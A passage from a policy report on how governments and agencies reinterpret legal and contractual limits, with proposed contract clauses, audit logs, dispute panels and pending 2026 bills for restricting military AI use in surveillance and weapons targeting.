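States used some of these methods long before militaries bought AI. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of how states treat their treaty obligations, describes an example from trade. The main trade agreement banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese steelmakers promised to limit their sales to the United States without an official quota. In arms control, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised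 not to conceal them deliberately. The next treaty banned shelters that interfered with verification.

The moves differ in how much the constraining party could have noticed beforehand. A reference to "Department policy" or the word "intentionally" is in the text when a company signs, so the company shares some of the responsibility. A new route or an internal definition may appear only years later.

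### Innocent explanations

Chayes and Chayes think states seldom break treaties deliberately. They blame most apparent breaches on ambiguous language, a lack of capacity to comply, and the time that large changes take. Of these, ambiguity matters most for the cases in this report.

The need to specify general words explains the FBI's filter tool fairly well, at least the first time, because someone had to decide whether picking a name from a menu was a query. Lee and colleagues consider the objection that all law works like this, since the tax code also depends on technical definitions. They answer that in other fields people can see the results. If the securities regulator categorises a security in a new way, the brokers who trade it notice, but outsiders cannot see what a classified programme's definitions permit. The need to specify therefore explains why an agency defines its terms, but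 not why nobody outside the agency could dispute the definition.

Sometimes technology changed in ways the text didn't anticipate. This best explains the bundled messages that the NSA picked up under Section 702. It is also a good partial explanation for purchased data, because Congress wrote the main statute on stored data in 1986. It helps to explain the British weapons doctrine too. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that the doctrine called existing weapons "automated" because they followed predefined rules. Machine learning, however, is meant to produce systems whose rules nobody has explicitly programmed, and a weapon built that way might be neither "automated" nor "autonomous" under the doctrine. But technological change doesn't explain why an outdated definition survives. Cheaper storage made the 1982 meaning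 of "collected" more useful to the agencies, so they had little reason to revise it.

Bad drafting explains more than critics tend to allow. The NSA's rulebook defines "acquisition" as a kind of collection, but Lee and colleagues found that some passages imply acquisition comes before collection and others imply the reverse. The rulebook also treats all collection as selective, so the "bulk collection" that President Obama restricted could not exist in the NSA's own terms. Lee and colleagues think the NSA probably just failed to distinguish "acquisition" from "collection". An agency set on evasion would presumably have written more consistent definitions. Anthropic's footnote about insiders also looks like careless drafting, since one of the company's own staff couldn't explain its wording.

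Sometimes both sides know that a phrase is vague and accept it anyway, as in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The same may be true of OpenAI's contract, though the negotiations aren't public. That contract let the company announce red lines while the Pentagon kept the phrase "all lawful purposes". If both sides knew the wording was vague, neither can fairly complain that the other redefined the limit, though employees and customers who relied on the company's announcement still can.

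Greater precision only partly solves the problem, because a constrained party can argue that whatever a detailed list omits is allowed. OpenAI's amendment already has this weakness, since it mentions the use of purchased data but not of intercepted messages.

### How government lawyers reach permissive readings

Much of what happens inside governments lies between honest specification and bad faith. Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor who once worked for the Pentagon's general counsel, interviewed national security lawyers from four administrations. In *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (2021), she distinguishes the "best view" of the law, which an impartial judge would probably reach, from a merely "legally available" reading, which an advocate could plausibly argue. The lawyers work for agencies that often want to take the action under review, so they can easily settle for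 an available reading.

Hathaway's clearest example is the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith. On 30 January 2003 he told Tony Blair that the UN Security Council's resolution on Iraq, correctly interpreted, did not authorise an invasion without a further Council decision. He then met American officials in Washington. On 12 February, the day after he got back, he told a colleague that there was a "reasonable case" for the opposite reading. He later explained that this meant a case he would be content to argue in court, though he might lose. He was now judging the same resolution by an easier test. Hathaway thinks this shift was important to his decision, but accepts that nobody can be certain.

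John Brennan, a senior security official under President Obama, said he had never known the administration's lawyers to prevent something officials thought was in the country's best interests. However, the lawyers may have ruled out some options before he saw them. Hathaway applies her argument mainly to the use of force, and less to surveillance of Americans, where courts and Congress still play a significant role. The phone-records programme suggests that a court helps less when nobody argues against the government.

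The event that prompts a legal decision also influences the result. According to Ingber's *Interpretation Catalysts and Executive Branch Legal Decisionmaking*, a lawsuit against the government gives more influence to litigators, who ask whether they can reasonably defend what it has already done. They tend to argue for the broadest view of its powers, and that position is hard to abandon later. They also reuse language from earlier briefs, so small changes in interpretation become entrenched without a senior official choosing them. Unless they win, critics who sue over a limit may therefore entrench the interpretation they oppose.

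The internal checks may also be weakening. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan 2017) describes legal review in the executive branch as increasingly informal, spread across many offices and mixed with policymaking. According to *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps 2025), the second Trump administration appears to have bypassed the Justice Department's normal review when making some aggressive constitutional claims. Similar pressures presumably affect employees of an AI company who must decide whether its safety policy allows a launch.

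### Telling evasion from honest specification

Secrecy is the most obvious warning sign. Deeks explains in *Secret Reason-Giving* that having to give public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse. But secrecy isn't proof of evasion. *Secret Law* (2018) argues that secret law can serve practical security needs and that some of it is essentially benign. An enemy could use the details of an operation, but the legal argument for it usually reveals much less. On that basis, the case of purchased data looks bad, because the purchases are widely known but the executive branch still hasn't published its full legal rationale.

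Officials seldom interpret a rule until some event forces them to, so even honest readings tend to come at convenient moments. This makes timing weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems in two of the cases. The NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk for more than four years before the government justified this with the word "relevant", which suggests that the lawyers were looking for a legal basis for an existing programme. OpenAI's note about long-range autonomy also came just when the company needed it. An inconvenient answer from lawyers, such as the Justice Department's about the FBI's filter, is stronger evidence of good faith.

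The best evidence that a party is interpreting a term dishonestly is a gap between what it means by the term internally and what it lets outsiders believe. James Clapper's answer to Wyden showed this gap, as did Britain's attempt to reassure the public with a definition written for officers. An honest interpreter who knows that listeners will misunderstand a term can explain it.

Another useful test is whether the constrained party would accept the same reading from a rival. In the 1980s Congress insisted that President Reagan's missile-defence research follow the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems, which banned testing their components in space. The Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed rules, and Chayes and Chayes say it applied them conscientiously. But the rules were classified and often depended on design limits that outsiders couldn't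 observe. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Likewise, the Pentagon would hardly agree that a foreign army buying American soldiers' phone locations isn't watching them.

Together, these signs make deliberate evasion hard to prove in most of the cases. The evidence of it is strongest for Clapper's answer and, if the press accounts are right, for the FBI's second filter, because by then the Justice Department had said what counted as a query.

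### The limits that held

People notice a limit when someone leaks a document, files a lawsuit or accuses a company of breaking its word. When a lawyer stops an operation before it happens, there is usually nothing to report. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two centuries of US foreign relations in which there was a serious question of whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. Governments also obey some limits that they could probably ignore. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a law. Clarke and Epps note that the executive branch still complies with some such provisions.

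But a good record of compliance can mislead as well. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music funding. Orchestras in her district now rehearse much less than those in a rival district that has kept up its funding, yet she counts about the same low number of mistakes at concerts in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose treaties they expect to keep, and many treaties require only modest changes from what states would have done anyway. Under its own definition of autonomous weapons, Britain had no trouble keeping its promise not to develop them.

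The cases in the table can't establish how often constrained parties redefine their limits, because they include few limits that held and omit any secret reinterpretation that hasn't leaked. The most useful comparison would be with limits that required a real change and still held. One candidate is the 2015 rule against using a phone company's name as a search term. It ended the NSA's bulk demands for call records, and no public evidence shows that the agency got around it before the authority lapsed in 2020.

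## How to write enforceable limits on AI use

The ban on using a phone company's name as a search term probably held because Congress named that specific result and ruled it out under any reading of the law. The parties to an AI contract can also rule out specific results, and they can use other drafting methods to address other ways of shifting a term's meaning. Each method has drawbacks, and a company that insisted on all of them would probably never get a contract signed.

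### Defining the forbidden act

Many failed definitions depended on the agency's own categories, such as whether staff had "targeted" someone or run a "query". A contract can instead define a prohibited act by its effect on people. For example, a ban on using a model to trace the past movements of someone in the United States applies whether the agency bought or intercepted the data, and whatever it calls the search.

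The main drawback of such definitions is that they easily cover too much. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would stop the Pentagon from using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of inferring an individual's religion, among other things. The word "outcome" rules out the defense that surveillance was only incidental. But the ban protects everyone in the world, so the Pentagon would break it if a model translated a captured letter and noted that the writer was Muslim. If officers can't obey a rule as written, they will decide for themselves which parts to follow.

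Wittes suggests that Anthropic define "mass surveillance" more narrowly, as covertly acquiring bulk data on Americans, and exclude the analysis of data that the government already holds lawfully. This would allow some harmless uses, such as studying vaccination records or mapping where Americans live in an area the military may bomb. But it would probably also allow the use Anthropic most wanted to prevent, analysing purchased location records, because the government buys the records before using the model.

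The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a definition by purpose can work. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty's lists of chemicals mainly determine what inspectors monitor, so a state can't argue that a new nerve agent is legal because it isn't listed. The condition about quantities makes it harder to lie about purpose, since a country that says it is making pesticide can't easily explain a thousand tonnes of nerve agent. An AI contract could likewise require the data to fit the stated purpose, so that a command that says it is protecting one base would struggle to explain why it needs a month of phone locations for a whole city.

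The Chemical Weapons Convention's weak point is that it permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control" without defining the phrase. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 100 hostages died, most of them from the gas. States argued for years about whether the exemption allowed such chemicals. In 2021 the members voted that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement, but Russia and several others voted against. An undefined exception for "force protection" or "national security" in an AI contract could lead to similar disputes about what it allows.

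Lists of examples make limits easier to enforce. If a contract explicitly forbids naming the people at a protest, a lawyer can't excuse it by arguing that "tracking" requires more than one search. Examples of permitted uses also reassure the customer, and could include Emil Michael's two scenarios, the incoming missile and the swarm of drones attacking a base. The contract should also state that the examples don't limit the general rule, so that nobody can claim a use is allowed just because the contract doesn't list it as forbidden.

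Numerical thresholds work well for defining words such as "mass" and "bulk". For example, a contract could require special approval before a model processes records about more than 1,000 people in the United States. That removes the argument about what "mass" means, but 1,000 is arbitrary, and a unit could run two batches of 999. The contract should therefore add up all searches for the same purpose over, say, 90 days. It should also count everyone whose records the model processes, not just the people the search starts from. The USA FREEDOM Act limited whom the NSA could start a search from, but the agency still received 434 million call records from 11 targets.

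### Fixing the meaning at signature

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was researching space-based lasers, announced a new reading in which the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed to an attached statement that the two countries would discuss limits on future systems based on "other physical principles". He argued that the statement would be pointless if the treaty already restricted those systems. He also relied on the secret record of the negotiations, which the Senate had not seen when it approved the treaty.

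The administration said it would keep to the stricter reading in practice for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn studied the records and concluded in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the stricter reading to the Senate in 1972. The next year, when the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it attached a condition requiring the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval, based on the text and on what the president's representatives had told senators. A president who wanted a different reading would need the Senate's consent or a new statute. Reagan replied that such a condition could not reduce his constitutional powers, so its legal force remained in dispute. But the condition made clear which evidence counted, and a later president could not easily rely on records the Senate had never seen.

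Before signing an AI contract, the parties could each answer written questions about what a ban covers, such as whether it applies to purchased location data or to a single search. They would then attach the agreed answers to the contract, because many contracts contain a clause that makes the signed text the whole agreement, which can stop a court from relying on earlier emails. The questions may prevent a deal, as one about bulk data apparently did for Anthropic, but without them the two sides would have the same argument later, in secret.

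Limits that refer to outside rules should also specify which version applies. Schiff's bill ties the Pentagon to its AI ethics principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the department could not loosen the bill's standard by rewriting the principles. A contract can also attach a copy of the rule, which avoids arguments about which version the parties meant. But a frozen rule goes out of date, and the supplier would not benefit if the department later adopted a stricter one. Freezing also can't make a vague rule precise. A contract that froze the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 would preserve the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon would still decide what was appropriate.

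For that reason, the customer should also have to disclose how it interprets the terms. If its lawyers conclude that a limit allows a new kind of use, they would have to tell the supplier's cleared staff within, say, 30 days. Agencies will object that legal advice is confidential, but they can disclose a conclusion without the memo behind it. A bigger danger is that lawyers will stop writing their conclusions down. A contract could discourage this by barring the customer from relying on an undisclosed reading in any later dispute.

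### Disputes under government contracts

Courts often read an unclear term in a contract against the party that wrote it. In federal contracting, this rule helps a company only if its own reading was reasonable and the ambiguity was not obvious. If the ambiguity was obvious, the company had a duty to ask about it before signing. OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it had not noticed the ambiguity in "unconstrained monitoring". If a company itself supplies a phrase such as "mass surveillance", a court may read it in the government's favour.

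The ordinary procedure also favours the government. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires a company to take its claim first to the contracting officer, who works for the agency. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims. The standard terms require the company to keep performing in the meantime, so the agency could accuse it of default if it switched off its model because of a disputed use. A company that wins normally gets money, but if an agency used its model to profile protesters, it may have no financial loss to recover.

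The government can end most contracts whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest. It pays for the work done and some related costs, but not the profits the company expected to make. Standard terms don't give the company the same right to end the contract. A company could try to negotiate that right in the "other transactions" that the Pentagon reportedly used for its AI deals.

Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a dispute. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and claimed that the contractors had defaulted. The contractors replied that the government had withheld secret technology they needed. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that when state secrets make such a defence impossible to judge, the courts should leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit. If the dispute were about how the military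 used a model on a classified network, the use would usually continue.

A contract could therefore send disputes about what its terms mean to a three-person panel whose members already have security clearances. Each side would choose one member, and those two would choose a retired judge to lead the panel. It would decide within ten days whether a use was allowed. The Pentagon would probably refuse to be bound by the panel's decisions, and agencies can agree to binding arbitration only under special rules. A more realistic version would let the defense secretary overrule the panel, but only personally and in writing, with a copy to the congressional defense committees so that Congress would know about each override.

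The company also needs remedies short of ending the contract. Termination would cost it the revenue and deprive the military of a tool it relies on, so officials may not believe the threat. A contract could set out smaller steps:

1. The customer explains the disputed use within five days.
2. The supplier may suspend that kind of use, but not the whole service, while the panel decides.
3. After a confirmed violation, auditors review all of the responsible unit's work for six months.
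4. After a second violation, the unit loses access.
5. After repeated or deliberate violations, the supplier may end the contract.

The contract has to state the right to suspend explicitly because the contractor has a duty to keep performing. A right to suspend also carries a risk, since commanders can't plan operations around a tool that may stop working during a battle. The contract could exempt operations already under way, but the Pentagon might then interpret that exemption very broadly.

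The supplier also needs to be able to use these steps without being punished. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups argued that the procurement rules protect nobody if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a supply-chain-risk finding. The groups had an interest in the outcome, but the D.C. Circuit's later ruling made the concern more serious. A contract could record both sides' agreement that raising a dispute in good faith is not evidence of a security risk. The secretary would keep his power under the statute, but he would find that agreement awkward to explain away in court.

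### Checking classified use

These remedies work only if someone discovers the violation. The military could keep a tamper-evident log on its own classified network that records every run of the model, including the unit, the data source, the stated purpose and the answer. The log should include runs that staff don't label as searches, because the FBI's filter tool escaped the audits when the bureau didn't count it as a query.

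Auditors could check a random sample of runs instead of reading them all. If one run in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a violation, but a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that auditors can recognise a violation, which is harder if staff have split a task into innocent-looking steps. Auditors should therefore examine all of a user's runs from the same week together.

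The auditors could be cleared outsiders or staff of the Pentagon's inspector general. Outsiders are more independent, but the military will trust them with less. Either way, the audits should be routine. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a demand amounts to an accusation. The log would be a sensitive record of military operations and an obvious target for spies, but the supplier and the public could receive yearly totals of audits, violations and disputes without learning about any operation.

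### A surveillance clause

The following clause could replace the surveillance terms that OpenAI published.

1. The customer shall not use the system to identify, locate or profile a person in the United States or a US person abroad, or to pick such people out of a larger set of records.
2. This applies to a single search, to data without names, and to data that the customer bought, intercepted while targeting someone else, or received from another agency. It applies if the customer knew or should have known that the use would have this result.
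3. The customer may do these things if a judge has approved them for that person, if the person has consented, or if they are necessary to prevent an imminent death or serious injury. In an emergency, the customer must notify the review panel within 72 hours.
4. Forbidden uses include naming people whose phones were near a protest, summarising what an American wrote to a foreign target, and scoring a population for signs of extremism.
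5. Permitted uses include checking visitors to a base against a watch list, mapping where civilians live in order to protect them, and managing the department's own staff records. The customer may also summarise a foreign target's messages if the summary leaves out what Americans wrote and who they are.
6. The examples do not limit the general rule.

In the courthouse case, the clause explicitly forbids the search, so the lawyer can no longer argue that the data has no names, that one search isn't tracking or that the aim was to protect troops. The only remaining way around the clause is the emergency exception, which a command could invoke by claiming that someone in the crowd was planning to shoot soldiers. Sometimes that would be true. But the command would have to defend the claim to the panel within three days, and a threat from one person would hardly justify identifying everyone.

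In the Istanbul case, the analyst may ask what the supplier has been discussing, as long as the summary leaves out the customer in Ohio. The analyst needs a judge's approval to ask what the customer wrote. This requirement restricts the government more than any other part of the clause, because the law lets agencies run such searches without a warrant, and the customer's messages may contain the information the analyst needs. The Pentagon would probably reject it. A weaker version could replace the judge with a named senior official who gives written reasons for each search, which would still leave a record for the auditors.

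### A weapons clause

Many proposals for weapons require a "human in the loop", but that phrase is a poor basis for a contract. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the "loop" means driving the car, the driver is in it, but if it means controlling the speed, the driver is only watching it. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the human must do. He prefers "meaningful human control", which he thinks the Pentagon already applies in a disjointed way. A contract needs something more concrete than either phrase:

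1. The system shall not choose, rank or assign targets for a weapon, or guide a weapon to a target, unless an officer has approved that target, or each member of a discrete group, for that attack.
2. The officer must have seen the evidence that identifies the target, and must set an area and a time limit. A class of objects, such as "enemy tanks in this valley", is not a group.
3. Approval ends when the time runs out or when the system and the weapon both lose continuous track of the target. The attack must then stop until an officer approves the target again, even if there is no radio link.
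4. No officer may approve more than 20 targets an hour without a second officer's review.
5. These rules do not apply when the system helps to stop incoming missiles, shells or uncrewed aircraft and an operator can halt it.

In the tank case, the model may decide which tank the drones hit first, because an officer has approved every tank in the formation. If the tanks scatter, the drones may attack those they have tracked continuously. They are not allowed to search for the rest, so the lawyer's argument that "they remain the same tanks" no longer helps. Schiff's bill has a similar rule for uncrewed weapons that lose their radio link, but it lets them attack targets that an operator has "previously selected", so a lawyer could still argue that the commander had selected these tanks twenty minutes earlier.

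An enemy that learned of the clause could exploit it by jamming the radio link and driving into a forest. The clause would also forbid any use of the model in the offensive autonomous weapons that senior officials can approve under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon might accept that for a language model in a distant data centre, but is unlikely to accept it for software it bought to run on drones.

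The hourly limit is meant to stop officers from spending only 20 seconds on each name. At 20 targets an hour, one officer would need 1,850 hours to approve 37,000 names, compared with about 206 at the reported pace. An officer could still wait out the three minutes without considering the target. The limit also becomes a burden in a large war, when a headquarters may have hundreds of genuine targets in an hour and too few officers to review them.

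OpenAI's filters can't detect whether an officer has approved a target, so the contract could require a signed approval record with each request and require the model to refuse requests without one. An officer could sign a false record, but auditors would then have a document with the officer's name on it.

### The Senate's 2026 defence bill

Congress could impose limits like these on every supplier at once. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

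Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would in effect ban the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would write the Pentagon's own flexible phrase into law, which would help somewhat because the department could no longer drop it on its own. The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its use. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record how it selected its targets. The department would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

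The draft bill requires weapons to comply with Defense Department policy, which the department can change. This requirement is less dangerous than the similar reference in OpenAI's contract because it adds to the bill's other duties, whereas OpenAI's clause forbids a use only where policy already requires human control. The bill's enforcement looks weaker, because it assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure the weapons work as expected, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

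The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it doesn't qualify the ban with a phrase like "appropriate levels." It doesn't forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that in the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The committee also used substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The bill defines its main term, "ultimate human responsibility", whereas the directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. Under the bill's definition, a commander or operator can understand a weapon's situation, supervise the weapon, step in or stop it, and make sure that it complies with the law. But the power to supervise or stop it applies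 only "when appropriate given system design", and the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". An engineer could design a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, and a lawyer could then argue that stopping it was not appropriate given its design. The bill's provisions for finding problems are better. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal, and the military would have to record cases in which a system selected the wrong target, even if it never fired.

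Schiff's bill is the strictest on surveillance. The Pentagon would need an individual court order, or some other legal requirement, before using AI to work out where anyone in the United States had been. It could not buy Americans' personal data from brokers, or take it from another agency that had obtained it in a way the bill bars the Pentagon from using. The bill's definition of personal data includes "anonymized" records that someone could link to a person or a household, so location data would not be exempt just because it has no names.

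But even this bill has a drafting error that a hostile lawyer could exploit. It bans combining purchased data for any purpose prohibited "under paragraphs (1) through (4)", but it seems to mean the prohibitions in subparagraphs (A) through (D). A judge would probably correct the mistake, but the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret the sentence before a judge did.

According to Bloomberg Law, the committee's draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers it less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. Unless the final text defines "monitor" and "track", lawyers could again argue that a single search doesn't count as monitoring or tracking.

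The rules then stalled because of other disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, but that on 14 July a motion to open debate in the full Senate got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212, with an unrelated voting bill attached. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed one.

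### Contract or statute?

A statute binds the Pentagon whichever company it buys from, whereas the military can avoid the limits in one supplier's contract by giving the forbidden work to a competitor. But a contract can be ready in weeks, include much more technical detail, and rely on filters and logs that the supplier builds into its service.

Contracts and statutes both depend on someone being able to object. A company can at least raise a dispute about its own contract. People an agency has watched under a loose reading of a statute usually don't know it, and without evidence they have trouble getting a court to hear them. The most useful law might therefore set minimum terms for every military AI contract, such as published limits on use, complete logs and a panel with security clearances to hear disputes. Companies would then no longer lose business by asking for these terms.

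The Pentagon's main objection to strict terms is that they give an unelected company control over an elected government. The objection has some merit for the surveillance clause above, which would require a judge's approval for searches of Americans' messages. A House amendment to require a warrant for most such searches failed on a tied vote in 2024, so a company that insisted on the clause would be using its market position to get a rule that Congress had declined to pass.

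But Congress has not required the Pentagon to run those searches with any particular company's model either. Wittes argues that a company may decide which uses to sell its product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy something else. The Pentagon had alternatives, since it announced agreements with eight other companies in May 2026. If one company's model were far ahead of the rest, its terms would work more like a law, and the objection would be much stronger.

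The objection is also stronger against a company that grants exceptions by phone than against one with fixed terms. The company decides very little once the contract begins if a government official has signed a written clause, both sides have agreed on examples in advance, and a neutral panel settles disputes. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses", isn't especially democratic either, because executive-branch lawyers usually make the first decision about what is lawful, and voters can't read their opinions.

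A contract could give elected lawmakers the final word by stating that a limit ends if Congress passes a law that expressly authorises the use it prohibits. Without the word "expressly", the Pentagon could argue that a statute requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" had replaced every stricter weapons clause it had signed.
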